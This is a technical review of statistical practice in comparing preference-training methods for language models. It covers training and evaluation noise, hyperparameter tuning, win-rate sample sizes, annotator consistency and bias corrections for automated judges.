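Sharing seeds seems to have narrowed the published intervals in some comparisons but not others. Without pairing, a 95% interval from 16 runs per condition would extend about 0.7 standard deviations on each side. In 16 comparisons of different ways to store the agent's experience, the intervals extended only about 0.5 on average. In tests of the paper's remedy, which blends the requested and achieved weights, they extended about 0.7, so pairing barely narrowed them (own calculations). A likely explanation is that the storage changes barely altered training, so two runs with the same seed stayed similar, whereas the remedy changed what the agent learned from.

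Sharing seeds between two human feedback methods is most promising when the new method is a small modification of the old one, such as a different filter for doubtful labels. It is less promising for PEBBLE and PrefPPO, which use different RL algorithms. Researchers can measure the correlation between the methods' results in a pilot, but they should choose between the paired and unpaired tests before the main experiment, because trying both and reporting the better result is a form of multiple testing.

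Bonin and colleagues also show how to report comparisons that find no significant difference. After they applied Holm's correction to the 16 storage comparisons, one remained significant (p = 0.022). It showed a benefit on one task, but the effect went in the opposite direction on the second task. For the other 15, they tested whether each effect was smaller than half a standard deviation in either direction, rather than simply reporting "no difference". Six passed and nine were inconclusive, even with 16 runs per condition.

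## Comparing preference training methods for language models

Tests such as Welch's need several training runs per method, because a single run gives no estimate of training noise. Papers that compare preference training methods for language models often use only one run per method.

### Why one run is common

Computing time is much of the reason researchers train only once per setting. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (*The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, 2026) trained language models with DPO under many combinations of settings, once each. This took about 8,450 hours on H100 graphics processors, so five runs of each combination would have taken about 42,000 hours (own calculation). They list the single seed among their limitations.

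Small models are far cheaper to train repeatedly than large ones. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained 20 variants of DPO five times each on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. This took about 30 processor-hours, or $90 at Li's price of $3 an hour. A model with 7 billion parameters took about six hours per run on one processor using LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. At the same price, five runs each of two methods would cost about $180 (own calculations). Cost is therefore a good explanation for training a very large model only once, but not for doing so with models this small.

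Researchers also use their computing time to try more settings instead of repeating runs with different random seeds. Trying six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight methods takes 192 runs, even with only one seed per setting (own calculation).

### What an error bar over test questions leaves out

Papers with one training run per method can still report error bars, which usually reflect variation across test questions. These show how much the trained model's score might change on a different set of similar questions, but not how much it might change if someone trained the model again.

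In the fine-tuning study *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, two runs with different seeds scored 7.5 points apart, more than twice the ±3.4-point error bar for a test of 1,000 questions. A third run scored within 0.2 points of the better of the two. The study used training that imitates example answers, without preferences, so it is only indirect evidence about preference training.

Ignoring training noise produces many false winners. Suppose two methods are equally good, but the true accuracy of the trained models varies between runs with a standard deviation of 3 points. A researcher trains one model with each method, tests both on 1,000 questions, and declares a winner if the difference is significant at the 5% level, counting only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. If the models answer about half the questions correctly, the researcher declares a false winner in 36% of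 comparisons instead of 5%. With 10,000 questions, the rate rises to 75% (own calculations, treating the two models' errors as independent). A larger test measures the difference between the two trained models more precisely, but that difference comes mostly from chance variation between training runs.

### Seeds that change only the answers

A language model normally picks each word at random from the probabilities it has calculated, and a setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the model always picks the most likely word, which is called greedy decoding. At higher temperatures, the same trained model can answer the same question differently each time, so a random seed is set for generating answers as well as for training. A paper can therefore report "five seeds" when each method was trained only once and the seeds varied only the answers.

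Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) propose RePO in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*. RePO is a variant of DPO that treats a preference as a judgment of how far an answer falls short of the best available one. Their main maths results use greedy decoding, but in an appendix they tested the models again at temperature 0.7 with seeds 41 to 45. In these repeat tests, a model with 1.7 billion parameters averaged 76.1% with DPO (95% interval 75.0 to 77.2) and 79.3% with RePO (95% interval 78.3 to 80.4) on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems.

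The intervals are good evidence that one trained RePO model answers better than one trained DPO model. Kim and colleagues claim only that the comparison is robust to sampling. This does not show that RePO is the better method. If training noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, two equally good methods would differ by at least this much about 25% of the time (own calculation).

The same study also shows how little sampling seeds can reveal. In the main results, DPO on a 4-billion-parameter model scores 56.7% on MATH, a harder maths test, and the interval from five sampling seeds is 56.0 to 56.6. In a later comparison, apparently with the same model, data and test, DPO scores 63.7%. RePO scores 65.5% in both places, so its lead shrinks from 8.9 points to 1.8 (own calculation). Different settings or a different training run might explain the difference between the two DPO scores, but the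 sampling noise is too small to explain it.

The settings also favoured RePO. For the maths experiments, Kim and colleagues tuned the settings only for their two versions of RePO, which ended up with a learning rate ten times that of DPO and the other baselines.

Researchers can use both kinds of seed correctly if they treat each training run as one observation. With n training runs, each tested m times, the standard error of a method's average is

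$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\rm train}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\rm eval}^2}{n \times m}}$$

Suppose training noise has a standard deviation of 2 points and evaluation noise 1 point. The mean score from one training run tested 15 times then has a standard error of 2.0 points, compared with 0.9 for five runs tested three times each. Treating the 15 scores from one run as independent would give a standard error of about 0.26, an eighth of the true value (own calculations).

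### When evaluation noise alone is large

On very small tests, evaluation noise can hide a difference even without training noise. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) re-tested models that other groups had trained to solve maths problems. Many of these models were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, so this evidence too comes from a method related to preference training.

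They tested nine models with 20 sampling seeds each. One of their tests, AIME'24, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points between seeds. The 15 is probably a range rather than a standard deviation, which can't exceed 9.1 points if a model samples its answers to 30 problems independently (own calculation). Even 5 points is larger than many claimed improvements. Running the same model on different computers also changed its AIME'24 score by up to 8 points.

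Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested published models under one standard procedure. Reinforcement learning gave little or no significant gain when applied to models already trained on a stronger model's worked solutions. On AIME'24, recent 1.5-billion-parameter models all scored within the range that their starting model produced with different seeds. However, an average over ten seeds varies much less than a single score, so a model's average can fall within that range even if the model really improved. The results are good evidence that the original papers had not demonstrated their gains, though not that every gain was zero.

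Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten evaluation runs on tests this small. These runs take little compute compared with training, but none of the seeds in their study changed the training, so even ten runs measure only one trained model.

### How much the settings matter

DPO has two main settings: the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, and the drift penalty β. Mahadik and colleagues measured the effect of both on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They had a language model judge the answers and used the results to compute Elo ratings.

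At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst of 16 combinations of DPO settings were 295 Elo points apart, so the best model should win about 85% of comparisons with the worst. DPO gained 176 points over its starting model, which is a win rate of 73%, but the worst combinations left the model below its starting point. A new method can therefore appear to beat DPO by a wide margin only because DPO had poor settings.

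Copying good settings from another study is unreliable. Mahadik and colleagues ranked nine combinations of settings at every model size. The rankings agreed fairly well among the three larger models, with correlations of 0.48 to 0.82, but the rankings for the two smallest models both correlated negatively with those for all three larger ones. Rankings also changed with the training data. At 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination on one preference dataset was the worst on another.

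Each combination had only one run, so some of these rankings are due to chance. Chance is unlikely to explain all of them, because pure noise would not make the three larger models agree consistently. The winner at each size is much less certain than the finding that settings matter.

The study also tested a way to tune with less compute. After about 30% of training, the ranking of the combinations already correlated at 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, so researchers can drop weak candidates early. But the early and final scores come from the same run and share its random variation, so a high correlation between them does not show that a second run would give the same ranking.

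Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, saved computing time by searching for β with the learning rate fixed, then searching for the learning rate with β fixed. With six values of β and four learning rates, this takes about ten runs instead of 24 (own calculation), but it can miss a combination that works well only when both settings change together. Mahadik and colleagues recommend searching them jointly.

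### Eight methods with comparable tuning

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested how many published advantages over DPO remain when every method gets a proper hyperparameter search. It compared eight methods that, like DPO, train directly on a fixed set of preference pairs.

Two of the eight methods, ORPO and ASFT, originally combined imitation of good answers and preference learning in one stage and had no β. Gorbatovski and colleagues trained all eight in the same two stages, imitation and then preference learning, and added a β to ORPO and ASFT. They tried at least six values of β for each method and generally four learning rates, but only one learning rate for SimPO on the 8-billion-parameter model and three for DPO and IPO on the Llama models. The whole study took about 651 processor-days.

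Adding a separate imitation stage raised ORPO's win rate on one instruction-following test from 14.8% to 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%. On a summarizing task, tuning β raised ASFT's win rate by 43.4 points to 87.2%. Researchers who left β at 1 would have reported a win rate of about 44% (own calculation) and concluded that ASFT hardly works.

The table gives each method's win rate, in per cent, at its best settings. A 3-billion-parameter model generated the summaries, and an 8-billion-parameter model generated the answers to instructions.

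| Method | Objective | Summaries | Instructions (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 19.0 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 19.1 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 17.3 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 13.5 |

Seven of the eight methods score within 2.4 points of each other on the summaries, and the test used only 500 summaries. On the instructions, SimPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, but the 95% interval for that lead is about −0.2 to 5.2 even before accounting for training noise (own calculation). None of the other seven methods clearly beats DPO in this table.

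The results differ by type of objective. A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. A pointwise loss pushes the preferred answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down separately. Suppose the two scores, already multiplied by β, are 1 and 0. DPO's pairwise loss is then 0.31 and ASFT's pointwise loss is 1.01. If both scores rise by 2, the ranking of the answers and DPO's loss stay the same, but ASFT's loss rises to 2.18 (own calculations). Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise methods use part of a model's capacity on such shifts, which do not help it tell good answers from bad ones.

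On the instructions, all four pairwise methods scored higher than all four pointwise ones. If the type of objective made no difference, this would happen in one of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four, which gives the published one-sided p-value of 0.014, the smallest possible with groups of this size. This comparison is stronger than any between two single methods because it uses eight separately trained models, and a lucky run affects only one of them. The same complete separation appeared with a different model, Mistral 7B, and with the 8-billion-parameter model when each method's three best settings were averaged.

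The results on the 3-billion-parameter model were mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues argue that the type of objective matters only when a task is neither too easy nor too hard for the model. This explanation fits their data, but they developed it to account for those data. They also ran separate experiments to test it.

DPO's best learning rate on the 8-billion-parameter model was the highest in the search, so DPO might have done better with a higher one.

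### Twenty variants with five seeds each

Li's study repeated its training runs, unlike most of these comparisons. It ran all the methods in one codebase on Qwen 2.5 models, using preference pairs that the models generated from GSM8K's training problems. The main test was accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Li compared each of 19 variants with ordinary DPO using Welch's t-test and a Bonferroni threshold of 0.05/19, or 0.0026.

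None of the 19 methods was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse. The table shows five of them. DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points. We calculated the intervals from the published averages and standard deviations, without correcting for multiple tests.

| Variant | Average (%) | Difference from DPO | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
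| ORPO | 53.9 | +4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | +3.9 | 0.8 to 6.9 | 0.019 |
| Hinge | 49.9 | +0.1 | −3.3 to 3.5 | 0.94 |
| AlphaPO | 41.7 | −8.1 | −14.4 to −1.8 | 0.020 |
| SimPO | 38.2 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | Below 0.0001 |

The data do not support Li's conclusion that changes to the loss function bring negligible gains of about 1 point. ORPO's interval excludes a gain of 1 point and extends up to 6.9. Adjusted for all 19 tests, the interval would run from about −2 to 10 points (own calculation), which includes both no gain and a very large one. Even Hinge, which scored almost the same as DPO, could be 3 points better or worse.

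Li also states that five seeds give 80% power to detect a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. The actual power is about 20% at the usual significance threshold and 2% at the corrected one. After the correction, five seeds would give 80% power only for a difference of about 3.4 standard deviations, or nearly 8 points (own calculations). The study was therefore almost certain to find no winner unless some variant was far better.

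In a follow-up, researchers could compare ORPO with DPO in a single planned test, training each five more times with new seeds. If the true gain is 4.1 points, this test would detect it more than 80% of the time (own calculation). At 14 to 27 minutes per run, it would take less than five processor-hours. The true gain is probably smaller, because ORPO ranked highest of 19, so ten new runs per method would be safer.

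ORPO's gain, if real, may not come from how it uses preferences. Its original loss also trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, and in another of Li's comparisons, plain imitation of correct solutions scored 54.4%.

### Different seeds, identical runs

Li discovered partway through that changing the seed had not changed most of the training. Full fine-tuning of a pre-trained model always starts from the same weights, and methods such as DPO do not generate new answers during training, so the main source of randomness is the order of the training examples. PyTorch's DistributedSampler sets that order, using seed 0 unless the program specifies another. Li's program did not, so every run used the same examples in the same order and produced exactly the same model. DPO scored 51.18% with all three seeds.

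On its own, the resulting standard deviation of zero could have made DPO look extremely stable. After Li fixed the fault, three new DPO runs scored 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below the earlier figure. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Each original score came from a single run that happened to score high.

The fault makes it unclear whether the runs for the 20 variants differed between seeds. Li reports that 12 of the variants ended with exactly the same training loss for all five seeds, which suggests the runs were identical. But identical models should get identical scores under greedy decoding, and the published standard deviations are all at least 0.6 points. The averages for DPO and SimPO are closer to the scores after the fix than to those before it, so the runs for those two methods probably did vary. Until someone resolves the contradiction, the p-values for the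 other variants are less trustworthy.

Anyone can check whether the seed affects training by training twice with different seeds and comparing the final losses. If the losses match to the last digit, the seed had no effect.

### SimPO from worst to best

Li claims that SimPO was the worst method on small models and the best on a large one. The table shows the GSM8K accuracy, in per cent, of five methods, including plain imitation. The last column scores the same 7-billion-parameter models with a more flexible rule for finding the final number in an answer.

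| Method | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters | 7 billion, flexible scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 |

The 1.5-billion-parameter scores are averages of three runs with the fault fixed. Li did not repeat the 7-billion-parameter runs after the fix. The published spread for imitation, DPO and SimPO at that size is ±0.0, which is what the fault produces, so each score at that size effectively comes from a single run.

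SimPO's lead over DPO at 7 billion parameters is 26 questions out of 1,319. By this report's calculation, which treats the models' errors as independent, that lead would not be statistically significant even without training noise. With flexible scoring, DPO ranks first and SimPO drops to fourth. Li attributes part of the reversal to SimPO's well-formatted answers. This is plausible, and it would mean the ranking reflects formatting as well as skill at maths.

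SimPO's improvement relative to imitation is better supported. SimPO scored 15.7 points below imitation on the smaller model and 9.4 points above it on the larger one, and training noise of about 2 points can't explain a change that large. The improvement still depends on the scoring rule, because SimPO leads imitation by less than 1 point with flexible scoring.

SimPO's poor result on the small model may come from its settings. Without using the starting model as a reference, SimPO compares the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) of the two answers, multiplies the difference by β and subtracts a margin γ. Li used a β of 0.1 and a γ of 0.5. With these values, the probability that SimPO's loss assigns to the observed preference exceeds 50% only when the preferred answer's average log-probability is more than 5 higher, which makes its tokens over 148 times as probable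 on average. Gorbatovski and colleagues followed the recommendation of SimPO's developers and set γ to half of β on the 8-billion-parameter model, where the corresponding factor is 1.6 (own calculations). They also tried a β of 0.1 for SimPO, but their best values were between 0.5 and 2.0.

Li used default settings for every variant, arguing that most practitioners do the same and that tuning was unlikely to change the conclusion. That argument is weak for SimPO, although its default settings are not bad everywhere, since SimPO got the top score with them at 7 billion parameters. The apparent reversal could be a change in which method is best, or only in which settings suit SimPO. Mahadik and colleagues found the second kind of change for DPO.

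Li makes two other claims that rest on too little data. On MATH, SimPO moved from last place to second, but all five methods tested there scored within 0.54 points of each other, less than the standard error of a single score (0.63 points, own calculation). Li also suggests that DPO is less stable at 3 billion parameters, based on two runs that scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Those two scores are consistent with a standard deviation anywhere from 1.3 to 91 points (own calculation).

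*RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (2025), by Spangher and colleagues, is the largest comparison Li cites, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs. Li notes that it used a single model size, so it could not have tested whether rankings change with size.

### Tuning first, then repeating

No study here combines a full search over settings with repeated runs of the winners. A comparison of a new method with DPO could do both:

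1. Train both methods once at every point of an equally large grid of settings. If the best setting is at the edge of the grid, extend the grid.
2. Fix the best settings for each method and discard the scores from the search.
3. Train each method ten more times with new seeds, and check that the final losses differ.
4. Test every model on the same questions. If the answers are sampled, average the repeated tests into one score per training run.
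5. Compare the two sets of ten scores with Welch's t-test and report the interval for the difference.

With 24 settings per method, the search takes 48 runs and the repeats take 20, adding about 40% to the cost of training. At Li's speed and price for a 7-billion-parameter model, the whole comparison would cost about $1,200. After the sampler fix, SimPO and KTO runs had standard deviations of about 2.2 points on the smaller model. With that much noise, ten runs per method would reliably detect a difference of about 3 points (own calculations).

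## Measuring win rates with human and automated judges

Many answers cannot be marked right or wrong, so the score is often a win rate. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) defines it as people's average preference over a set of prompts. A single win or loss carries little information, so detecting a small advantage takes many judgments.

### How many judgments a win rate needs

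If two models are equally good, each judgment is like a coin toss, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The win rate from n independent judgments then has a standard error of 0.5/√n. Let δ be the true win rate minus one half. As with training runs, δ has to be 1.96 standard errors for a two-sided test at the 5% level, plus a margin for power, which is 1.28 for 90%. Setting δ = 3.24 × 0.5/√n and solving for n gives

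$$n = \frac{3.24^2}{4\delta^2} \approx \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) recommends this formula for planning. For a true win rate of 56%, δ is 0.06 and n is 2.63/0.0036, or about 731. The other rows follow the same steps (own calculations).

| True win rate | δ | Judgments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.20 | 66 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 263 |
| 56% | 0.06 | 731 |
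| 53% | 0.03 | About 2,900 |
| 51% | 0.01 | About 26,000 |

Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time in the comparison by Rafailov and colleagues. Detecting a true 58% win rate takes about 410 judgments (own calculation).

The formula counts only decisive judgments. If people call 30% of comparisons a tie, getting 731 decisive judgments takes about 1,040 comparisons (own calculation). A paper should also report the share of ties, because a 56% win rate means less if most comparisons were ties.

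Lee suggests estimating δ from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments, and gives an example with 50 judgments and a win rate of 56%. The 95% interval for that win rate runs from 42% to 70%, so the number of judgments needed could be 66 or many thousands (own calculation). As with training runs, it is safer to choose the smallest win rate that would matter and plan for that.

### Close comparisons on Chatbot Arena

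Lee applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter their own prompts and choose between answers from two anonymous models. Of the 34 pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, six (17.6%) had margins of 0.10 or less, which means the better model won at most 60% of the time. The median margin among those six was 0.072, which requires about 500 votes. Lee's summary applies the 500-vote figure to all pairs with margins of 0.10 or less, but a margin of exactly 0.10 needs only 263.

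With only 34 pairs, the true share of close comparisons could plausibly be from 8% to 34% (own calculation, treating the pairs as independent). The share is probably higher for comparisons between preference training methods, because two such methods usually start from the same model and use the same data, whereas the Arena pairs were often very unequal, with a median margin of 0.32.

Lee also compared Arena with MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of curated prompts. For pairs of models that appeared in both, results varied about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. Lee concludes that curated prompts make differences between models easier to detect.

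The evidence for this conclusion is weak. Almost every Arena prompt had only one vote for a given pair of models, so the Arena figure of 0.102 combines real differences between prompts with chance variation in single votes. On MT-Bench, Lee could separate the two, and they came to 0.066 and 0.015. Comparing the Arena figure with the MT-Bench total gives a ratio nearer 1.3 (own calculation). Also, if each prompt is judged once, less variation between prompts doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed, because the variance then depends only on the overall win rate. Less variation helps when several people judge each prompt, or when the curated prompts also produce larger margins. The median published margin was smaller on MT-Bench (0.285) than on Arena (0.321), although the two sets contain different pairs of models.

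Curating prompts also changes what a win rate measures. A model that wins on a fixed set of reasoning and writing tasks may not win on the requests users make.

### Why clever allocation often fails

Lee proves that concentrating on the most revealing prompts does not save many judgments when the difference between two models is spread across all types of prompt.

The information in one judgment is roughly proportional to the square of the margin, the distance between the win rate on that type of prompt and 50%. Suppose there are four equally common types and the new model wins 56% of the time on each. Every judgment is then equally informative, so the comparison takes about 731 judgments however the researcher divides them among the types. If the new model instead wins 74% of the time on coding prompts and 50% on the other three types, the overall win rate is still 56%, but a researcher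 who knew to use only coding prompts would need about 46 judgments (own calculations).

Usually nobody knows in advance which types of prompt account for the difference. Lee's proof considers the worst case, in which the whole difference lies in the type with the fewest judgments relative to how common it is. The best protection is to match each type's share of the judgments to its share of the prompts.

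Lee also tested a two-stage method, which spends a few judgments on every type and then concentrates on the types with the largest observed margins. In simulations, it helped when the difference was concentrated but did worse than proportional allocation when the difference was spread out. In replays of existing votes, it had no average benefit on Arena. On MT-Bench, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, barely above the 5% rate at which a test would find a difference between equal models.

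The proof has several limits:

- It ignores constant factors, so a method that halved the number of judgments would not contradict it.
- It uses squared margins, which have no sign. A model that wins 60% of coding prompts and loses 60% of writing prompts counts as detectably different, but its overall win rate may be 50%.
- It assumes that judgments are independent and leaves out ties.

If an evaluation concentrates on one type of prompt, its win rate applies only to that type. An overall win rate has to weight each type by how common it is.

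### Repeated prompts and repeated people

Ten people who judge the same two answers do not provide ten independent judgments. If one answer contains an obvious mistake, most of them will choose the other. The design effect measures how much such repetition increases the variance of the win rate. With m judgments per prompt and a correlation of ρ between judgments of the same prompt, it is

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

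Suppose a study collects 1,000 judgments, ten for each of 100 prompts, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.2, or 2.8, so the study is only as precise as one with 1,000/2.8, or about 357, independent judgments. Collecting more judgments of the same prompts could raise that number to at most 100/0.2, or 500, which is still below the 731 needed to detect a 56% win rate reliably. Judging 731 different prompts once each would be enough (own calculations).

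The same formula applies to annotators, who may differ consistently in what they prefer, such as short or detailed answers. If 20 people make 50 judgments each and the correlation within a person is only 0.05, the design effect is 3.45, and the 1,000 judgments carry as much information as 290 independent ones. If the study has both kinds of repetition, the design effect is 1 + 1.8 + 2.45 = 5.25, and the 1,000 judgments are equivalent to about 190 independent ones (own calculations).

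Lee found that repeated prompts added almost no variance on Arena, because over 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. That check did not cover multiple votes by the same person.

A bootstrap can allow for both kinds of repetition:

1. Record the prompt, the annotator and the result of every judgment.
2. Redraw the prompts with replacement, and count how often each one appears.
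3. Redraw the annotators in the same way.
4. Give each judgment a weight equal to its prompt's count multiplied by its annotator's count. A judgment whose prompt appears twice and whose annotator appears three times gets a weight of 6, and one whose annotator does not appear gets zero.
5. Calculate the weighted win rate.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the win rates is the interval.

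If each prompt has only one judgment, redrawing the annotators alone is enough, and redrawing both prompts and annotators would make the interval too wide. With only a few annotators, the bootstrap interval will be too narrow, as it is with only a few training runs. In that case, it is better to calculate one win rate per annotator and run a t-test on those rates.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also resamples both items and raters, and reports that accounting for differences between raters raises p-values. It recommends collecting more responses per item, which seems to contradict the example above, probably because it favours measures of how opinions on an item are distributed, and these require several opinions per item. For a simple win rate, it is usually better to collect each additional judgment on a new prompt. Either analysis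 needs a persistent identifier for each rater, which many public datasets omit.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

People also disagree with their own earlier answers. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found an annotator who rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They argue that such mistakes are not random. Random mistakes would pull the win rate towards 50% and make a real difference harder to detect.

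In one study, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The study measured each person's consistency by comparing the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as self-harm or privacy, with the variance in random groups of their ratings. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average. Removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

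The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five raters per prompt and counted a rating above 50 as harmful. Using only the consistent half of the annotators flipped the labels of 17 prompts compared with using all of them, and using only the inconsistent half flipped 11. The dataset has 150 prompts, so 17 flips would be 11%, and the published 18.6% probably adds the two counts. Some labels would also flip if the annotators were divided at random, especially for prompts with ratings near 50.

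Another weakness of the inconsistency measure is that it compares ratings of different prompts. Someone who carefully distinguishes mild from serious prompts about self-harm will have a high variance within that theme and may look inconsistent, while someone who rates every such prompt near 100 will look consistent and strict. The 13-point difference is good evidence that this filter changes the result, but weaker evidence that the filter removes people without real opinions.

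Removing annotators can change what a win rate measures. Suppose half the annotators prefer method B 62% of the time and the other half choose at random, so B's overall win rate is 56%. Removing the second group raises the win rate to 62% and reduces the number of judgments needed from 731 to 183, but B leads either way. If the second group instead prefers B only 36% of the time, perhaps because they dislike long answers, B's overall win rate is 49%, and removing them turns a slight loss into a clear win (own calculations). Researchers should choose the rule for excluding annotators before they see the results, base it on annotators' answers to repeated identical questions, and report the win rate with and without the exclusions.

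### More verdicts do not remove a judge's bias

Most comparisons of preference training methods now use a language model as the judge. This can produce 10,000 verdicts cheaply, but they all reflect the biases of one model, as if a single annotator had given them.

Suppose people like methods A and B equally, but B produces longer answers and the judge prefers the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time. After 100 verdicts, the 95% interval for B's win rate is about 45% to 65%, which includes 50%. After 10,000 verdicts, it is 54% to 56% (own calculations). More verdicts reduce the random error but not the bias, so the larger study is more likely to produce a false winner.

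Some judges also favour the answer they see first. Researchers can remove this bias from the win rate by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the two verdicts. Swapping the order does not remove bias towards a particular length or style, because an answer has the same length and style in either position.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is typical of good current practice. Weng and colleagues trained several models by RL and used GPT-4.1 to judge three of their five main benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, one of those three, a 4-billion-parameter model improved from 14.7 ± 0.7 to 22.0 ± 0.9, where ± is the standard deviation over three runs. The untrained models have similar standard deviations, so the runs appear to be repeated tests rather than repeated training. The standard deviations don't account for any bias in the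 judge. Weng and colleagues also ran a small blinded check with order-swapped judges and three human annotators, which they acknowledge was too small to be a statistically powered human evaluation.

### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small set of human labels can remove the bias. People judge a random sample of the comparisons, the automated judge judges all of them, and the researcher measures how far the judge's win rate is from the human one on the shared sample. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) subtracts this gap from the judge's win rate on the remaining comparisons:

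$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat y_j - y_j)$$

Here p̂ is the judge's win rate for B on the comparisons without human labels, and m is the number of comparisons with human labels. ŷ is 1 if the judge preferred B, y is 1 if the person preferred B, and each is 0 otherwise.

In an invented example, an automated judge prefers B to A in 57% of 10,000 comparisons. People and the judge both assess another 500. People prefer B in 260 of these (52%), and the judge agrees in 200. People prefer A in the other 240, but the judge prefers B in 90 of them. The judge therefore prefers B in 290 of the 500 comparisons (58%), which is 6 points higher than the rate for people. Subtracting this gap from 57% gives a corrected win rate of 51%.

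A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human win rate and adjusts it only as far as the judge deserves:

$$\hat\theta = \bar y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\rm shared})$$

where ȳ is the human win rate on the shared sample and p̂_shared is the judge's. If λ is 0, the formula ignores the judge, and if λ is 1, it gives the basic correction. In the example, the best value is 0.38, and the estimate is 52 + 0.38 × (57 − 58), or 51.6%.

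An older method, the Rogan-Gladen correction, comes from medical testing. It uses the judge's sensitivity q₁, the share of human choices for B that the judge gets right, and its specificity q₀, the same share for A:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here q₁ is 200/260, or 0.77, and q₀ is 150/240, or 0.625. The table compares the methods (own calculations).

| Method | Win rate for B | 95% interval |
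|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 verdicts | 57.0% | 56.0 to 58.0 |
| People alone, 500 labels | 52.0% | 47.6 to 56.4 |
| PPI | 51.0% | 46.1 to 55.9 |
| PPI++ | 51.6% | 47.6 to 55.7 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 49.5% | 39.0 to 59.9 |

Of these methods, only using the judge alone would lead us to declare B the winner. With PPI++, adding the 10,000 verdicts to the human labels improves precision about as much as collecting 90 more human labels, for a total of 590. An unlimited number of verdicts would be equivalent to only about 95 more labels. Basic PPI is less precise than the human labels alone.

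The judge in this example agrees with people 70% of the time, which is realistic. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with human votes on Arena 68% of the time. If the judge agreed 90% of the time on evenly matched models, 500 human labels plus unlimited judge verdicts would give an estimate about as precise as 1,400 human labels alone (own calculation).

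Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, tested the corrections on Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models. They treated 10% of the votes as known, which left 41 to 49 human labels per pair, and repeated the random split 1,000 times. In three of the six combinations of judge and pair, intervals from the uncorrected judge never contained the human win rate. PPI++ intervals contained the human win rate about as often as intended and were 27 to 30 percentage points wide, while Rogan-Gladen intervals were 76 to 96 points wide. Ordinary 90% intervals from the same human labels alone would be about 24 to 26 points wide (own calculation), so PPI++ removed the judges' bias but gave no visible gain in precision over using the human labels alone.

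Lee, Zeng and colleagues reached a similar result with the Rogan-Gladen formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). None of the seven judges they tested on Arena was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat the human labels alone. By their formula, a judge must be right about 85% of the time when the models are evenly matched (own calculation). GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, which is apparently easier to judge.

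They prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works if B wins more often in the labelled sample than in the other comparisons, as long as the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes in both sets. That difference in win rates would bias PPI. If researchers choose the labelled comparisons at random from the full set, they don't need this protection, and PPI++ is the better choice. Most such corrections also assume that earlier votes did not influence which models people compared next. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) develops a correction for rankings where earlier votes did influence later comparisons.

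### A correction for one comparison may fail in another

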